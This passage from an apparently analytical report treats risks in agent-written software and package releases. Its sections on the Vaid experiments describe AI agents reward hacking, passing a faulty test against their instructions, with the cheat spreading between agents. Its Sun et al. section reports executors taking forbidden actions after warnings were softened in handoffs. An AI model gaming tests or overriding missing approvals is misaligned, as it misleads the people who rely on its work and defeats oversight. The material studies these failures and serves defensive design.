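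This calculation assumes that the downloads came at an even rate, but they may not have, because mirrors and security scanners often fetch a new package soon after it appears. Downloads are also not the same as installations, so neither figure is the number of affected computers.

Faster detection would have made almost no difference here. Halving the 14-minute detection time would have prevented about 60 downloads, while cutting the response time from nearly eight hours to one would have prevented about 3,400. The company that raised the alarm couldn't remove the release, and those who could acted late. A monitoring system for agents therefore needs a person or a fixed rule with permission to stop the spread at once. A temporary block is the natural choice because it is easy to lift if the alarm is false.

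### False alarms

Automatic blocking is practical only if most alarms are real. Nobody knows how many releases are corrupted, but suppose it is one in 10,000 and that a rebuild always exposes it. The number of false alarms then depends on how many of the 9,999 clean releases don't match their rebuilds.

| Comparison | Clean releases that match | Clean releases flagged | Chance that a flagged release is the corrupted one |
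|---|---|---|---|
| Byte comparison on PyPI | 19.1% | about 8,100 | 1 in 8,100 |
| Equivalence rules on PyPI, same-source rebuilds only | 78.9% | about 2,100 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Equivalence rules on PyPI, all rebuilds that produced a wheel | 74.0% | about 2,600 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Byte comparison in Debian | 98.29% | about 170 | 1 in 170 |

The PyPI rates come from Dietrich and White's tests of OSS Rebuild. The 19.1% and 78.9% figures have different denominators, so the fair comparison with 8,100 flags is 2,600, not 2,100. None of the PyPI figures includes releases that the tool could not rebuild at all.

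At 15 minutes per flag, one person would need a year to review 8,100 flags and about four months to review 2,600. In either case, almost all the flags would be harmless, and people who see thousands of false alarms tend to stop looking carefully. At Debian's rate, the review would take about a week. Making builds reproducible, as Debian has done, is a better remedy than trying to review thousands of flags more carefully.

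Computing time is the smaller expense. The rebuilds took about 24 days on a single 12-core computer and produced 1.8 terabytes of data. Each of two tools was run on 10,449 releases, so an attempt took about 100 seconds on average. If JavaScript packages took no longer to build, 25 such computers could keep up with npm's estimated 21,600 updates a day. A registry could easily afford this, but a small project might not be able to afford to rebuild all its dependencies.

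### Reviewers that miss the same errors

Adding a second reviewer can reduce the number of errors that get through. Suppose reviewer A misses a faulty change with probability 0.1 and reviewer B with probability 0.2. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Of 1,000 faulty changes, on average, A misses 100, B catches 80 of those, and 20 get through.

But B may find the same changes difficult. If all 100 changes that A misses are also among the 200 that B misses, then all 100 get through, and the second review has achieved nothing. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between:

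P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is zero if the misses are independent. With ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.08, so 80 faulty changes get through. This moderate correlation removes three-quarters of the benefit calculated by simple multiplication.

AI reviewers are likely to miss the same errors, because many models learn from similar data and the reviewer is often the same model as the author. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, which did not measure how many errors such reviews miss.

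Using a different model as the reviewer may not help either. In the tests of YUL, both models entered outdated versions in every GitHub Actions run. If either had reviewed the other's work from memory, it would probably have missed the error. A reviewer that checks another source, as YUL does with its registry lookups, adds more than a second model relying on the same outdated information.

Shared errors can also spread faster, since many agents can write the same wrong line in unrelated projects on the same day. The one advantage is that someone who finds the error can search for it everywhere else.

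### How a cheat spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad practices from one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this with 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in.

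Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway, or by stopping and reporting the fault. It could also cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer to pass the test, which its instructions forbade.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of each teammate's earlier code. Code that had passed the visible tests was labelled accepted, and the rest was labelled rejected. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work.

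In the first round, when the file was still empty and there was nobody to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and no such sentence.

In one experiment, catching cheats did not reliably stop workers from cheating. An AI reviewer based on the same model as the workers read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the file, almost always labelled rejected, went on to cheat. The reviewer's results also show that two copies of a model don't always share blind spots. The reviewer may have done well because the cheat plainly broke a written rule, whereas an honest mistake usually comes from something the model does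 not know.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in every network. On one problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread also depends on the task.

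Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had labelled, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

A cheat of this kind resembles latent corruption because it is wrong code that passes the visible tests. If agents model their code on accepted code, one bad change can lead to others before anyone finds it. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for copies of the original cheat would not have found the others.

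The experiments don't show that honest mistakes spread in the same way. The agents were under pressure from a test they could not pass honestly, and in most experiments Vaid had planted the first cheat. Nothing the agents wrote went into real software, and most of them ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat, so an organisation could avoid much of this problem by choosing its model carefully.

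### Warnings that weaken between agents

When agents divide up a job, the agent that finds a problem is often not the one that acts on it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested whether a warning survives the handoff. In one of their office tasks, a company wants to send a summary to an outside vendor before a deadline, but security approval is missing. The test has three stages:

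1. A reviewer with all the information identifies the missing approval as a reason to stop.
2. A model writes a handoff, such as a summary or a plan.
3. A third model, which sees the handoff but not the full policy, chooses what to do.

The main experiment had 1,296 runs, and the reviewer identified the problem in every one. When the handoff passed on the reviewer's finding directly, the finding was never weakened, and no executor took a forbidden action. The results were much worse when the handoff changed the form of the warning.

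| Type of handoff | Warnings that lost their force | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Original finding passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Several rounds of summarising | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summary with fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |

The warnings often remained in the text. In one example, the handoff still mentioned the approval but called it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway. This helps explain why *Faithful, Not Corrective* found so little loss in handoffs. An agent can correctly answer a question about a missing approval without treating its absence as a reason to stop.

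In a separate test with 64 damaged handoffs, executors took a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero after Sun and colleagues restored the full warning: the instruction to stop, the missing requirement, the person responsible and a safe alternative.

Telling the executor to check for authorisation worked almost as well, with forbidden actions in 1.6% of runs, but the handoff remained damaged. This result is the closest to latent corruption because the run ends safely, so nobody has a reason to inspect the handoff, and a later agent without the same instruction could still act on it.

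These percentages don't measure how often warnings fail in ordinary work, because the study used synthetic tasks, handoffs designed to put pressure on the warning, and an executor instructed not to treat caveats as a reason to stop. The study is better evidence of how a warning can fail. A team can avoid this weakness by storing an unresolved finding as a fixed "blocked" status that a gate checks, so that no agent's summary can soften it.

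### Waiting before adopting a release

A project can reduce its exposure by refusing releases less than, say, three days old, without checking anything itself. Even a one-day wait would have kept out cline@2.3.0 and the malicious TanStack packages, which their owners began deprecating within hours.

The usual objection to waiting before installing a release is that it works only because other people install it first. If everyone waited three days and nobody examined the release in the meantime, the damage would start three days later. Whether the objection holds depends on how people find the fault.

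Let w be the waiting period. Let s be the time that scanners need to find the fault, counted from publication, and u the time that users need to notice it, counted from first use. If everybody waits, nobody uses the release until time w, and somebody finds the fault at s or w + u, whichever comes first. The time during which people use the faulty release is therefore:

exposure time = the smaller of s − w and u, or zero if s is less than w

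Suppose everybody waits three days before using a new release. If scanners find the fault and npm removes the release within eight hours, the exposure time is zero. The objection fails in this case because people can check new releases for malware without using them in their own software. The monitors that flagged cline@2.3.0 and Axios worked this way.

But the objection is largely right for honest mistakes and well-hidden backdoors. If no scanner can recognise the fault and users take 23 days to notice it, they are exposed for 23 days with or without the wait. A three-day wait only moves the discovery from day 23 to day 26. People found both the pytest breakage and the xz backdoor by using the software, not by scanning it.

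Attackers can also adapt. Malware that stays inactive for the first week will get past any monitor that only watches what a package does, though a monitor that reads the code may still find it. If thousands of projects rely on the same few scanners, they all share those scanners' blind spots.

Waiting also delays security fixes. If an agent at notes-api must wait three days before installing a new release, it has to keep a vulnerable version of Fastify for three days after the fix appears. Projects can make an exception for security fixes, but they should require an entry in a public vulnerability database, because an attacker can easily label a malicious release a security fix.

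On balance, a short wait is an easy and effective defence against noisy malware, provided someone is paid to examine new releases during that time. It does little against agents' unintentional errors.

### Choosing which changes to check

If reviewers cannot read everything, they can read a sample. Suppose a share f of all changes is faulty and a reviewer checks n of them at random. If the check always recognises a fault, the chance of finding at least one is:

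P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* uses this reasoning to plan random interviews that test whether researchers understand the work their AI tools produce. The same formula works for faulty changes, and the last row of the table applies it to the corrupted release in the false-alarm example.

| Share that is faulty | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
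|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 | about 23,000 | about 46,000 |

Random sampling works well for noticing that an agent has become unreliable. If a quarter of its changes are bad, checking 17 of them at random will almost certainly turn up at least one bad change. Sampling is almost useless, though, for finding a single poisoned release among 10,000.

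Reviewers can catch more harmful changes by concentrating on risky ones. Meta's risk score is a model that predicts which changes will cause an incident. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. A random 10% would catch about 10% of them.

Meta uses the score in RADAR, a system that decides which changes can go in without a human reviewer. A change must pass fixed rules, have a low enough risk score and pass review by an AI. For changes written by Meta's coding agent, RADAR also checks the standard prompt that produced them. The prompt must have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days, and each prompt has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Approved changes wait for a set time before they go in, so a person can still reject them.

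RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it merged caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reversed them a third as often. These results are encouraging, but RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe, so its rates ought to be lower even if its review adds nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not show that RADAR caused the difference.

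The bigger problem is that a risk score is based on incidents that somebody noticed. A kind of change that often causes silent damage may get a low score because nobody has traced any damage to it. The 60-day record has the same weakness. In the pairs of pull requests that Patel and colleagues collected, projects took a median of 88 days to repair the hidden defect, so a prompt could have a clean record while most of its defects were still undiscovered. Reviewers should therefore spend some of their time on randomly chosen changes, including ones with low scores.

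Daily limits on changes help even before anyone notices the fault. If a prompt causes the same mistake in every change and people take 30 days to notice, a limit of 10 changes a day allows at most 300 bad changes, compared with 60,000 at a limit of 2,000 a day.

### Staged rollout and reversal

A staged rollout gives a change to a small group first and to everyone else later. Meta does this with new software, and its engineers watch the logs so they can withdraw a change quickly. If cline@2.3.0 had gone to 1% of users first, there would have been about five downloads an hour instead of 500, and an eight-hour delay would have allowed about 40 downloads instead of 4,000. But an attacker who controls publication would presumably skip the stages, so the registry or the users' own installers would have to enforce them.

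The first group also has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If a bug affects one user in 1,000, a first group of 100 users has about a 10% chance of including anyone affected, while a group of 1,000 has about a 63% chance. Someone also has to notice the fault. A failed login shows up in the logs within minutes, but a wrong invoice total may go unnoticed until the customer checks it, long after the change has reached everyone. Staging works against latent corruption only if each stage includes an active check, such as recalculating a sample of the invoices.

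When detection comes late, the remaining protection is to undo the change by restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of the state from before the agent started work. This works only if the system's owners keep checkpoints for longer than detection is likely to take. A company that keeps 30 daily copies and finds an error 40 days after it occurred has no clean copy left.

Restoring an old checkpoint also throws away every good change made since. If agents make 100 changes a day, going back 40 days means losing 4,000 changes to remove one bad one. A log that stores the old value before each write is more useful. If an agent altered 200 invoice totals, the owners can reverse those 200 writes and leave the rest alone. They still have to find everything calculated from the wrong totals, which is much easier if the log also records what each agent read.

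Some effects lie outside the state the owners control. The owners cannot recall a package from computers that have already installed it, and withdrawing the Philadelphia tip would not have given back the time anyone had spent investigating it.

Agents that have read a bad change may keep imitating it after it is reversed. Vaid tested a version of this by adding a line to the shared file saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the cheat and penalised the cheater. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so most agents still followed the example. The cheat itself was still in the file, and Vaid did not test whether deleting it would reduce copying further.
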